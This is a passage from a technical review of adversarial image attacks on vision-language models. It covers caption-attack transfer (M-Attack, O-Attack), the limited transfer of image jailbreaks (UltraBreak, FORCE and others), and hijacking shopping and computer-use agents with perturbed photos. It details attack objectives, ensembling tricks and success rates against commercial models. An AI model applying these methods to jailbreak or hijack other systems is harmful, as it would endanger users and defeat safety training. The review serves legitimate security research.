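*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that convergence weakens when the test requires closer agreement on distances, although it finds some shared structure at the global scale too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but sees no consensus on what the models converge to. These positions are compatible if networks mostly agree on which inputs are similar but agree less on how similar they are.

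Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models, and two vision encoders may well agree more closely. If encoders share only neighbourhoods, the victim would probably pick up the target's general theme more reliably than its details. M-Attack's results on GPT-4o are at least consistent with this, since most images conveyed part of the target scene and few conveyed every keyword.

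### Similarity in the late layers

Nie and colleagues computed CKA on 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. They used two CLIP surrogates, B/16 and g/14, and the vision encoders of two open victims, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL 3.5, and compared the last five layers of each. They report three findings:

- Layers close to an encoder's output can have a CKA above 0.9 with one another.
- Within a CLIP model, image layers and text layers match across a whole block of late layers, and some earlier pairs match as well as the final pair or better.
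- Surrogates and victims are not most alike at their final layers. For g/14 and InternVL 3.5, some earlier pairs score higher.

Most earlier attacks use only the surrogate's final layer, so Nie and colleagues conclude that these attacks ignore signals that transfer better.

The third finding is weaker than it looks. Comparing five layers with five gives 25 pairs, only one of which compares the two final layers. If all 25 were equally similar apart from noise, a different pair would have the highest score 24 times out of 25. Nie and colleagues' formula also has no correction for width, which favours the wider g/14 over B/16. Width can't explain differences between layers of the same encoder, though, because they all have the same width.

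### How O-Attack uses those layers

O-Attack first computes the CKA between each layer of a surrogate and the surrogate's final layer, then keeps a block of late layers that resemble the final one. Nie and colleagues kept the last 15 image layers for g/14 and the last 4 of 12 for B/16 and B/32, along with a few late layers of each text encoder.

CLIP ends with a normalisation and a projection, which turn the final layer's output into the vector that training compares with captions. O-Attack applies both steps to every chosen layer, which gives several embeddings of the altered image for each surrogate, and moves them all towards the matching embeddings of the target image. A high CKA doesn't guarantee that this works, because two layers can have a CKA of 1 and still store their information in different coordinates, while the projection was trained on the final layer's coordinates. But each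 transformer layer adds its result to a running vector, so neighbouring layers largely keep the same coordinates.

The attack also uses text. A language model writes five captions each for the source and target images, and the attack rewards similarity to the target's captions and penalises similarity to the source's.

To keep the perturbation from overfitting, O-Attack uses dropout, randomly switching off a small share of the surrogates' internal connections at each step. The maximum share rises slowly during the attack. The image therefore has to match the target in many slightly different versions of each network.

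Finally, O-Attack combines the scores from three surrogates and ten random crops, or 30 scores per step. For both the image scores and the text scores, it maximises

mean − λ × variance

where λ sets how strongly disagreement counts. Suppose that one perturbation scores 0.5 on each of three surrogates and another scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the second has a variance of 0.087, so the attack prefers the first. The mean is necessary because a perturbation that fails equally on all the surrogates also has no variance.

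### What the ablations show

Nie and colleagues tested partial versions of the attack on six commercial models. The table shows success rates on the models where late layers helped most and least, along with the average over all six.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3.5 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| Mean-variance objective only | 39.0% | 62.0% | 59.8% |
| With captions | 41.0% | 76.0% | 60.7% |
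| With captions and late image layers | 59.0% | 76.0% | 71.2% |
| With late image layers and dropout, no captions | 52.0% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Complete O-Attack | 77.2% | 83.2% | 81.4% |

The CKA analysis motivates the late image layers more directly than any other part of the method. Adding them raised the average by 10.5 points, about a quarter of O-Attack's total lead over M-Attack. The gain was 18 points on GPT-5.4 and zero on Qwen 3.5.

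The largest gain, 20 points, came from the objective without late layers, captions or dropout. By default, this objective averages ten crops per step where M-Attack uses one, so some of the gain probably comes from averaging alone. Going from three crops to ten also raised the complete attack's average success rate from 71.7% to 81.4%, but increased the time per image from about 86 to 245 seconds.

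The effect of dropout is uncertain. Removing it lowered the average from 81.4% to 71.2%, but three other dropout schedules reached only 72.7% to 75.8%, little better than no dropout. These variants appear to have run on only about 100 images each, judging by their whole percentages, while the complete attack ran on 1,000. The step from captions alone to captions with late layers is more reliable than the final step because it compares two variants of the same kind.

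These ablations show that late layers help on most victims, but they don't show that similarity to the victim is the reason. Matching several layers also gives the image several related targets, which could reduce overfitting in the same way as extra crops or surrogates. A test of similarity could compare layers that have high CKA with the victim against equally late layers that have low CKA, but none of the ablations does this.

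### Agreement on photographs and agreement under attack

CKA compares how encoders arrange ordinary photographs, so two encoders can have a CKA of 1 and still respond differently to an adversarial image. Suppose that two neighbouring pixel values, a and b, are always equal in ordinary photographs, and that one encoder outputs a + b while another outputs 3a − b. Both output 2a for every photograph, so their CKA is 1. But if an attacker raises a by 0.06 and lowers b by 0.06, the second encoder's output changes by 0.24 and the first one's doesn't change.

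Real encoders do seem to disagree in this way about altered images. In Li and colleagues' tests, whole-image matching produced the images closest to their targets on the surrogate, but not on the victim. The success of random crops suggests that encoders also share some directions, and that an attacker has to avoid the ones peculiar to the surrogate.

CKA also can't explain why transfer depends on direction, because it gives the same score whichever encoder comes first. Images made on CLIP B/32 work well on B/16, but those made on B/16 work poorly on B/32. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance between types of network, with perturbations made on vision transformers working on older convolutional encoders but those made on convolutional encoders doing poorly on transformers.

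Nie and colleagues recognise part of this gap. They prove that a perturbation whose scores on the surrogates have a high mean and low variance also scores well on a victim, provided that the victim behaves like a reweighted mixture of the surrogate conditions. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and moderate reweighting (κ = 1 in their notation), the victim's score would be at least 0.4. They note that CKA similarity alone doesn't establish that a real victim meets this condition, and they measured CKA on only two open victims, one of which, LLaVA, itself has a CLIP encoder. Outsiders can't compute the CKA between a surrogate and the private encoders of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Even if the encoders agreed fully, we still wouldn't know what the connector passes on to the language model.

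### Does similarity predict transfer?

The most direct study is about image classifiers. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) computed CKA between many convolutional networks and measured how well attacks transferred between them. A decision tree predicted the success of some types of attack with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied across subsets of the data.

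The similarity scores in that study covered a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57 with an average of 0.45, which makes it hard to tell how much similarity matters. Complex networks such as DenseNet were less similar to the others, yet they were more vulnerable to transferred attacks. A decision tree can predict accurately from such a pattern, so its accuracy doesn't show that more similar networks share more weaknesses.

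Similarity between gradients may be a better predictor. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) tested what makes a good surrogate for attacking image classifiers. The success rate correlated strongly with how closely the surrogate's gradients matched the victim's and with the surrogate's smoothness, meaning how little its gradient changes when the image changes slightly. It correlated much less with the surrogate's accuracy. Gradient similarity compares how two networks respond to changes in the pixels, which CKA doesn't measure. Smoothness is a property of the surrogate alone, so it could help explain why transfer works better in one direction than in the other.

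*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that had the same design and training data but different random initial weights. Their expected transfer to 100 target models differed noticeably, so a surrogate's design and data don't fully determine how well its images will transfer.

There seems to be no comparable study for CLIP encoders and the VLMs they are used against, but some security work already uses CKA as a guide. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) advises organisations to test a model with some surrogates that have high CKA with it and some that have low CKA. This is a sensible way to cover different kinds of weakness, and the low-CKA surrogates protect the tester if similarity turns out to be a poor predictor of transfer.

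### A probe with four encoders

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) ran the same attack against four named vision encoders, one of the few such comparisons. The attack alters a product photograph by at most 8/255 so that a shopping agent told to buy the cheapest item picks an expensive one.

| Target encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
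| SigLIP-SO400M | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

Qian and Kang call the probe preliminary. The 82% matches their white-box result, so the drop of 30 to 43 points may mostly come from losing access to the victim's weights. The other three rates are still far above the 4% of cases where the agents chose the expensive item without an attack. If each rate comes from the main test's 200 shopping scenarios, the 7-point gap between EVA-CLIP and SigLIP could be chance, but the 13-point gap between EVA-CLIP and InternViT probably is not.

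The order could reflect how similar each encoder is to CLIP, but the probe doesn't test this because Qian and Kang report no similarity scores for the four encoders. The probe measures a choice between two products, which depends on more than the encoder, so its results can't be compared with the captioning rates in earlier sections. The encoders also don't fall into clear groups. Qian and Kang describe SigLIP as a true non-CLIP encoder, while Huang and colleagues treat it as a CLIP variant with a different training loss.

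### Shared ancestry and shared data

Some attacks may transfer because the surrogate and victim encoders are closely related, not because vision encoders in general learn the same features. Many victims have an encoder that is a CLIP model or started from one. Huang and colleagues name Flamingo, LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 as VLMs built on CLIP image encoders, and the encoders of Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 began as SigLIP models. Encoders without common weights may still have learned from the same kind of data, very large collections of captioned web images.

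Huang and colleagues found signs that an encoder's weaknesses depend on its training data. Universal perturbations made on encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures looked like such pictures. The ordinary CLIP encoders that their method chose most often also came from a variety of training datasets, which suggests that each dataset leaves somewhat different weaknesses.

The encoder-to-encoder scores of Zhao and colleagues give a rough check of whether shared training data helps transfer. They cover B/16 and B/32 encoders trained on either OpenAI's data or LAION. Images transferred better to a model of the other patch size when both models learned from the same source in three of four cases, by 0.02, 0.07 and 0.08 on the similarity scale, and worse by 0.02 in the fourth. The advantage is small, but OpenAI's data and LAION are both captioned web images, so the two sources were not very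 different.

The best evidence that shared ancestry doesn't fully explain the transfer comes from DINOv2, which doesn't descend from CLIP. Images made on two DINOv2 encoders fooled GPT-4o almost as often as images made on a comparable pair of CLIP encoders. Shared training data could still explain this, because DINOv2 and GPT-4o's encoder may have learned from many of the same photographs. GPT-4o's encoder could also derive partly from models like DINOv2.

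Researchers could separate these explanations by training the victim encoders themselves, with the same design and size and about the same accuracy, and attacking them all with images made on one fixed CLIP surrogate. The table shows how well the images should transfer to each victim if only one of the explanations were true.

| How the victim encoder learned | Shared ancestry | Shared data | General convergence |
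|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the surrogate | well | well | well |
| From scratch on the surrogate's image-text pairs | poorly | well | well |
| From scratch on unrelated image-text pairs | poorly | poorly | well |
| From scratch on unrelated images without captions | poorly | poorly | well |

The transfer probably has several causes. If so, it would fall row by row down the table, and the size of each drop would show how much each cause contributes. The encoders could be as small as B/32 to limit training compute. Researchers could also measure gradient similarity and chance-corrected CKA for every victim to see which one tracks the success rate.

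A further experiment would change the similarity directly. *AnchorRep* (2026) does this for text attacks on language models. It fine-tunes a model to lower its CKA with a second, frozen model, on the hypothesis that attacks transfer between models because they arrange inputs in similar ways. Researchers could fine-tune a vision encoder in the same way and train a control copy for equally long without the CKA penalty. If the penalised copy resisted transferred images better at the same accuracy, that would be much stronger evidence than any correlation that similarity contributes to transfer.

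## Why do image jailbreaks barely transfer when other adversarial images do?

The best caption attacks, computed on small public encoders, now succeed on leading commercial models in at least half of attempts. Image jailbreaks, which attackers use to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, work almost every time on the open model whose gradients were used to make them, but rarely on any other. Similarity between vision encoders can't explain this difference, because both kinds of image reach the language model through the same encoders.

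### Forty models and almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a research suite that combines several vision encoders and language models in one training framework. The team added 18 of its own with newer language models. Many of these models differ in only one part, so the experiment could show whether a shared encoder, a shared language model or safety training affects transfer.

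The attack was end-to-end and universal. The team took pairs of a harmful request qₙ and a compliant answer yₙ, and looked for one image x that made all the answers probable on every attacked model m:

maximise Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ( yₙ | x, qₙ ) over x

The image was 512 pixels wide and had no perturbation budget, which gave the attacker far more freedom than a caption attack at 16/255. The requests came from three collections, each with 416 to 48,000 training pairs. The team measured success on other requests from the same collections.

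Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions), and the team rescaled the ratings to a percentage. This harmful-yet-helpful score is an average rating, not an attack success rate. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5. A nonsensical answer scores low even though it isn't a refusal.

The team first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 steps, and safety training of the language model didn't affect the speed. None of the images worked on any other VLM, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, or when the team used a different starting image or collection of requests.

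Attacking several models at once didn't improve transfer either. The team built three ensembles of eight VLMs each and optimised one image for each ensemble. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one and reached the same loss. In caption attacks, by contrast, each extra surrogate usually raises the success rate on the victim.

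### Where jailbreaks did transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for victim models similar enough to the attacked model that transfer should be easy. They started from VLMs with the same vision encoder, language model and initial connector weights, and changed only how the training continued.

| Difference between victim and attacked model | Victim's score without the attack | Victim's score with the transferred image |
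|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes over the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two-stage training instead of one-stage | – | no transfer |

The attacked model scored about 87.5%. Extra training data therefore reduced the attack's effect by a third to two-thirds, and two more passes over the same data reduced it by about five-sixths. The image worked best on the checkpoints closest to the attacked one, after 1.25 and 1.5 passes, and less well after two and three.

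One-stage training updates the connector and the language model together from the start, while two-stage training first updates only the connector. The resulting VLMs perform about equally well, but an image made on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model.

Strong transfer appeared only in the last experiment, which used nine of these near-identical VLMs. Each time, the researchers held out one model as the victim and attacked the other eight together with a single image. The image scored close to the maximum on every victim except the two-stage model, which still resisted. Images made by attacking two models together transferred better than those made on one, but less well than those made on eight.

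This exception could matter to a company that lightly fine-tunes a public VLM and deploys it, because attackers can download the original and make variants of it. It helps attackers much less against GPT, Claude or Gemini, which have no public near-copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks and say that a different optimisation method might have changed the result. They also have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

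### UltraBreak

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest later claim of transfer. Its method, UltraBreak, uses one image, made on a single surrogate (Qwen2-VL-7B), for every request. The image has to keep working when moved, rotated or resized, and the loss rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. UltraBreak also rewords the request and adds an instruction about the form of the answer, so only part of the attack is visual. (The encoder-only attack mentioned earlier is by a different Cui and colleagues.)

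A classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark labeled whether each answer carried out the request. Across five open victim models, the average success rate rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On two other sets, it rose from 40.6% to 71.1% and from 35.1% to 58.5%. AdvBench gives the clearest evidence because most of the models refuse nearly all of its requests without an attack.

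The next table separates the effect of the image on AdvBench from that of the rewording.

| Model | Original request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

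On LLaVA-1.6, the rewording alone accounts for nearly the whole effect. On the other three victims, the image added 28 to 62 points, which is real transfer from a single surrogate. But the comparison didn't test the reworded request with an ordinary picture, so some of the gain might come from including any image at all.

Some victim models also gave answers that were less useful to an attacker than the surrogate's. On StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1, the surrogate's answers averaged 0.45, compared with 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 for GLM-4.1V.

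Transfer to commercial models was weaker. On a set of milder requests, UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 50 requests per model, so chance could explain the rise on any one of them. The combined rise of 12 points is about 2.4 standard errors, but the reworded request was not tested alone on these models.

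The effect disappeared on the larger models of 2025. GPT-5 complied with 24% of the requests without an attack and 26% with an attack, a difference of about one request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance fell from 30% to 20% under attack.

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in size between the surrogate and these models. In their tests with open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller victim. GPT-5 differs from a 7-billion-parameter model in its safety training and its vision encoder as well as its size, so we can't tell from the open-model trend which difference matters.

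### FORCE and the 2025 universal attack

Lin, Paren and colleagues (*FORCE*, 2025; CVPR 2026) made images on LLaVA-1.5 at a budget of 32/255. They counted an answer as a success only if it contained no standard refusal phrase and the HarmBench classifier judged it harmful. They tried up to 100 different images per request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. The table gives success rates on three sets of requests, first for a plain end-to-end attack and then for FORCE.

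| Victim | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61% / 69% | 35% / 44% | 70% / 73% |
| InstructBLIP | 84% / 92% | 26% / 28% | 49% / 49% |
| Idefics3 | 53% / 64% | 30% / 36% | 63% / 66% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% / 2% | 1% / 2% | 6% / 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% / 11% | 2% / 3% | 25% / 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% / 2% | 1% / 1% | 3% / 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% / 10% | 4% / 6% | 16% / 19% |
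| GPT-5 | 1% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 1% / 3% |

Lin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 70% on the commercial models, which mostly reflects one to three extra successes per set of about 100 requests.

The main comparison doesn't report how often models comply without an attack, which makes the high rates on older open models hard to interpret. In the UltraBreak tests, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21% of AdvBench requests without any attack, under a similar judge. Allowing 100 attempts also inflates the rate if the victim model's answers vary at random. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts.

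With one image per request, FORCE succeeded on 42% of MaliciousInstruct requests against Idefics3, 3% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2% against GPT-5 and none against Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 figure was still 2% with 100 images. The average number of attempts on GPT-5 was 98.02, and a failed request counts as 100, so the two successes must have taken one attempt each. GPT-5 may have answered those two requests even without the attack.

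Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimised a single image on three models (Phi, Qwen and Llama) and tested it on LLaVA-1.5. They report that it increased the share of unsafe answers, and they describe this transfer as a trend for LLaVA specifically. LLaVA was also the easiest model to attack, since even without an attack 18.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the others. A text-only attack raised LLaVA's share to 45.3%.

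The high rates in the same paper, 65% to 93%, are white-box results. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored each answer without the request, so it could count unsafe text that didn't help with the request and miss harm that only the request made clear. Rahmatullaev and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a jury of language models on an existing attack. On Phi, the success rate was 16.1% by Llama Guard and 3.8% by the jury. On LLaVA, it was 28.9% by Llama Guard and 38.4% by the jury.

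The most direct comparison between caption attacks and jailbreaks is on GPT-5. M-Attack, a caption attack, fooled it almost every time. Among the jailbreaks, UltraBreak made it comply with about one more request in 50, and FORCE reached a success rate of at most 3%, with twice M-Attack's pixel budget and 100 attempts.

### Changing the input and changing the representation

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a general reason for the failures. They argue that attacks on the data all models receive, such as text, can transfer, while attacks on the vectors inside a particular network transfer only if the two networks arrange their vectors in nearly the same way. Rylan Schaeffer worked on both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

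Their proof uses a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and then computes the output w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same output from a transformed vector:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to x affects both outputs equally. But the same change δ to each network's internal vector changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, which can be quite different.

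Suppose the first network has the vector (2, 3) and weights (1, 0), so its output is 2. The second stores the same information after a quarter turn, as (3, −2), with weights (0, −1), so its output is also 2. Adding (1, 0) to the first vector raises the output to 3, but adding it to the second gives (4, −2), and the output is still 2.

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network keeps on average about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the second, ignoring the sign. For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. The chance that the effect on the second network is more than 10% as large, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

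When Q is a rotation, the two networks have a CKA of 1, yet a representation-space attack hardly transfers between them. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that some pairs of independently developed language models had a CKA of up to 0.99, but the average cosine similarity between their vectors for the same text was below 0.05.

Experiments on three kinds of model supported the distinction:

- Ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights shared weaknesses in pixel space. Perturbations to their internal layers transferred poorly, although changes to the first layer occasionally worked.
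- In language models, the team optimised a set of vectors placed before the text. These vectors jailbroke the attacked model but almost never another one. They did transfer among 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model, whose vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9.
- In Prismatic VLMs, the team optimised a text suffix on two models and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and the suffix worked best on models with the same language model as the attacked pair.

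The suffix experiment gave the VLMs no image, so it mostly reproduces the transfer of text jailbreaks between language models. It does show that Prismatic models share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit through text.

Gupta and colleagues classify images as representations rather than data. They argue that text is the data for the language model in a VLM, while an image reaches it as vectors from a connector that exists only in that VLM. This doesn't easily explain caption attacks, which also change pixels and pass through the victim's own connector but transfer well. Pixels are data that all VLMs receive, and under the proof's assumptions a pixel attack would transfer perfectly. Jailbreak images barely transfer, so two VLMs that agree on ordinary photographs must compute quite different things from a jailbreak image.

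### Testing the connector explanation

The distinction fits the evidence better when applied to the attacker's objective. A caption attack is optimized to match the vectors of an ordinary photograph, which any victim's connector has learned to pass on to its language model. An end-to-end jailbreak is optimized to get a response from the surrogate's own connector and language model, so it can overfit to them, as in the earlier example of two connectors.

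The one-stage and two-stage models come closest to an isolated test. They had the same vision encoder and began with the same language model and connector, but the jailbreak did not transfer between them at all. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model is critical. But the training recipe also changed the language model's weights, so the test isolates the effect of the recipe, not of the connector alone.

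A caption attack on the same two models would be a useful control, but no one appears to have run one. Neither training recipe changes the vision encoder, so an image optimized only against that encoder would produce identical vectors in both VLMs. Each connector would probably handle those vectors as it handles the ones from other pictures.

Gupta and colleagues tried to isolate the connector's effect by bypassing it. They optimised the vectors that the connector normally outputs, using only the language model that follows, and these vectors did jailbreak other VLMs. They conclude that the connector is what prevents image jailbreaks from transferring.

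That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment allows another explanation. After the connector, no two of the compared VLMs had similar vectors for the same pictures, so the transfer can't have come from similar image vectors. It more likely came from related language models responding alike to the inserted vectors. An attacker also can't insert vectors into a commercial model, so the result is weak evidence about practical attacks.

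Two other findings suggest that the connector isn't the whole explanation. Rando and colleagues found no transfer between Chameleon models, which have no separate connector and instead turn images and text into tokens in one shared space. UltraBreak did transfer between open VLMs with different connectors, although it relied on end-to-end gradients.

### One goal image or many prompts

A caption attack has one fixed goal, which is to match the target image's embedding. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak image had to work with hundreds or thousands of requests, which might seem to make transfer much harder.

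The evidence gives little support to this explanation. The attacked models were jailbroken quickly whether the collection had 416 training pairs or 48,000, and attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one. Optimising over many requests should also make an image less likely to depend on the wording of one. Lin and colleagues state their objective for one request at a time, but their images still almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

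These experiments differ in their surrogates, budgets and scoring, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of training prompts. Isolating it would require running the same attack on the same models and varying only that number.

### Misreporting a scene or breaking a rule

A caption attack only has to give the model false information, while a jailbreak has to make it act against its training. Refusal training might therefore block a jailbreak but not a caption attack.

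Refusal training doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to transfer. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, safety training of the language model affected neither the speed of the attack nor its transfer. If refusals were the main obstacle, images should also transfer better when the attacker doesn't ask for anything forbidden. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bailey and colleagues that tried such attacks with an ensemble of two VLMs and also failed to show transfer.

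In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested an attack meant to insert a chosen phrase into a model's answers to harmless questions, such as a request to describe an image. They made a universal image with Rahmatullaev and colleagues' method on two to four open VLMs, then used AnyAttack's generator to turn it into a 16/255 perturbation for ordinary photographs. The answers changed in 66.4% of 6,615 tests, but content related to the chosen phrase appeared in only 0.76%, and the phrase itself appeared twice.

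Refusals were not an obstacle in these tests, so controlling specific text seems difficult in itself. However, the AnyAttack step confounds the result, because its generator works from a CLIP embedding of the universal image, and Liu and Lao believe that it erases part of the phrase. Hu and colleagues' low success rates on text recognition also suggest that specific text is hard to control, since their attacks needed specific words too.

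Refusal training may still matter on commercial models. It could explain why UltraBreak gained 28 points or more on several open VLMs and almost nothing on GPT-5, but so could filters that developers may have added outside the model. No experiment has tested both a transferred caption attack and a transferred jailbreak on versions of the same VLM with and without refusal training.

### Looser scoring

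A caption attack can succeed if the model's caption shares a theme with the target, while a jailbreak usually has to produce a harmful and useful answer. This could partly explain why jailbreaks transfer less, but M-Attack still succeeded against GPT-4o on most images at the stricter cutoff of 0.5.

The jailbreaks in the large study also transfer poorly under a more lenient measure. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss on the target answers, which would reveal a small shift towards compliance even if the model still refused. The loss fell slightly on the near-identical models with extra training data, but changed little or not at all on models outside the attacked ensembles.

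Scoring does explain some of the disagreement among jailbreak papers. Niu and colleagues, a different team from O-Attack's Nie and colleagues, had claimed successful transfer in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues examined that claim and found several reasons to doubt it:

- The attack counted as successful if the answer didn't begin with a standard refusal, so nonsense could pass.
- The paper gave no success rates without the adversarial image.
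- Its success rate of about 25% on LLaVA was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their VLMs without an attack.
- When they gave LLaVA the request from the paper's main example without any image, the model produced a nearly identical answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that random sampling alone changed success rates by about 10 points in either direction, while the success rates compared in the paper often differed by only 5 points.

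Liu and Lao showed the effect of scoring most directly, because they applied two scoring rules to the same answers. Counting any disturbance gave a rate nearly 90 times as high as counting only the attacker's content. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed fairly well with Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 110 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper calls Claude a "human labeller", but both are language models.

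One victim model, BLIP-2, accounted for a third of the tests and never changed its answer. The disturbance rate on the other three was above 99%. Reporting only this rate could make the attack look almost perfect, although it almost never got a model to produce the target phrase.

### Overfitting and the missing target

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks barely transfer because an image has too many degrees of freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities, while a 512-pixel colour image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. The optimiser can therefore find an image that exploits quirks of eight models at once without exploiting any weakness that other models share.

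The size of the search space can't alone explain why image jailbreaks barely transfer, because caption attacks also search an enormous space. Even if each pixel value can change by at most 16/255, a 224-pixel image allows about 10^230,000 perturbations. Early caption attacks did overfit, but M-Attack's random crops greatly reduced the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks had no comparable constraint.

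Lin and colleagues found direct signs of overfitting in ordinary image jailbreaks. Even on the surrogate, the attack failed after a pixel change of 8/255 (about 0.03) in the worst direction, or after a tiny change to the model's weights. The images also depended more on fine, high-frequency patterns, which carry little of a picture's meaning, as the optimisation continued. When they limited this dependence and made the attack less sensitive in the early layers, the success rate on Idefics3 rose from 53% to 64%.

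UltraBreak's ablation is the best isolated evidence for this explanation. The table shows AdvBench success rates when Cui and colleagues removed either the image constraints or the meaning-based loss.

| Version | Surrogate | Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen2.5-VL | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without image constraints | 63.3% | 27.7% | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| Without the meaning-based loss | 57.7% | 51.5% | 2.9% | 17.3% |
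| Complete | 72.7% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 30.0% |

Removing the image constraints led to a drop of 9 points on the surrogate and between 21 and 44 points on the victims, as expected if the unconstrained image overfits to the surrogate. This shows that the way the attacker optimises the image is one cause of poor transfer between open VLMs. The UltraBreak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it isn't the only cause on stronger models.

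Caption attackers can also choose a target photograph that already produces the desired answer on every competent VLM, so the altered image only has to resemble it. No ordinary photograph makes every model drop its refusals, so a jailbreak attacker has to find a substitute using the surrogate's responses, a disadvantage that better optimisation can't remove.

Pictures of written text come closest to such a shared target. FigStep, an older method that puts legible text in an image and uses no gradients, succeeded on an average of 66.5% of SafeBench requests across the five open victim models in the UltraBreak paper, compared with 40.6% without an attack. It needs a new picture for each request. UltraBreak's universal image also developed letter-like shapes when it was optimized to work under random transformations. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because many VLMs learn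 to read text in images, but they didn't test this separately from the other effects of the constraints.

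## What can a transferred image do to a web or computer-use agent?

A web agent is a VLM that operates a browser for its user, and a computer-use agent does the same with a whole desktop. An agent that misperceives an image may order the wrong product, whereas a chatbot would give the user a wrong description. In tests on commercial models from 2023 and 2024, images made without the victim model's weights produced the attacker's intended outcome in about 12% to 43% of cases. A later attempt on two newer models had almost no effect. Attackers exceeded 50% only when they had the weights of the victim model or of another part of the agent.

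### How a picture becomes an action

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe an agent as a loop:

y_t = M(x_t, b, h_t), a_t = P(y_t), E_t+1 = T(E_t, a_t)

At step t, the VLM M receives a screenshot x_t, the user's task b and the history h_t of earlier steps, and outputs text y_t. A parser P turns the text into an action a_t, such as a click. The action changes the computer's state from E_t to E_{t+1} according to the transition function T, and the agent takes the next screenshot.

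The attacker controls only a small part of x_t, such as one product photo in an online shop. The user didn't choose that photo and may never look at it closely. This attack differs from visual prompt injection, which *SnapGuard* (2026) describes as embedding explicit instructions in the rendered page.

The photo also reaches the model at a reduced size and surrounded by other content. Suppose a screenshot is 2,048 by 1,536 pixels and contains a square photo 384 pixels wide, and the agent halves the screenshot's width and height before encoding it. A model like Qwen3-VL, which makes one image token from each block of 32 by 32 pixels, would get 36 tokens from the photo and 768 from the whole screenshot, so the attacker would control less than 5% of the visual input. By the earlier calculation, the resizing would also halve the typical size of independent pixel changes.

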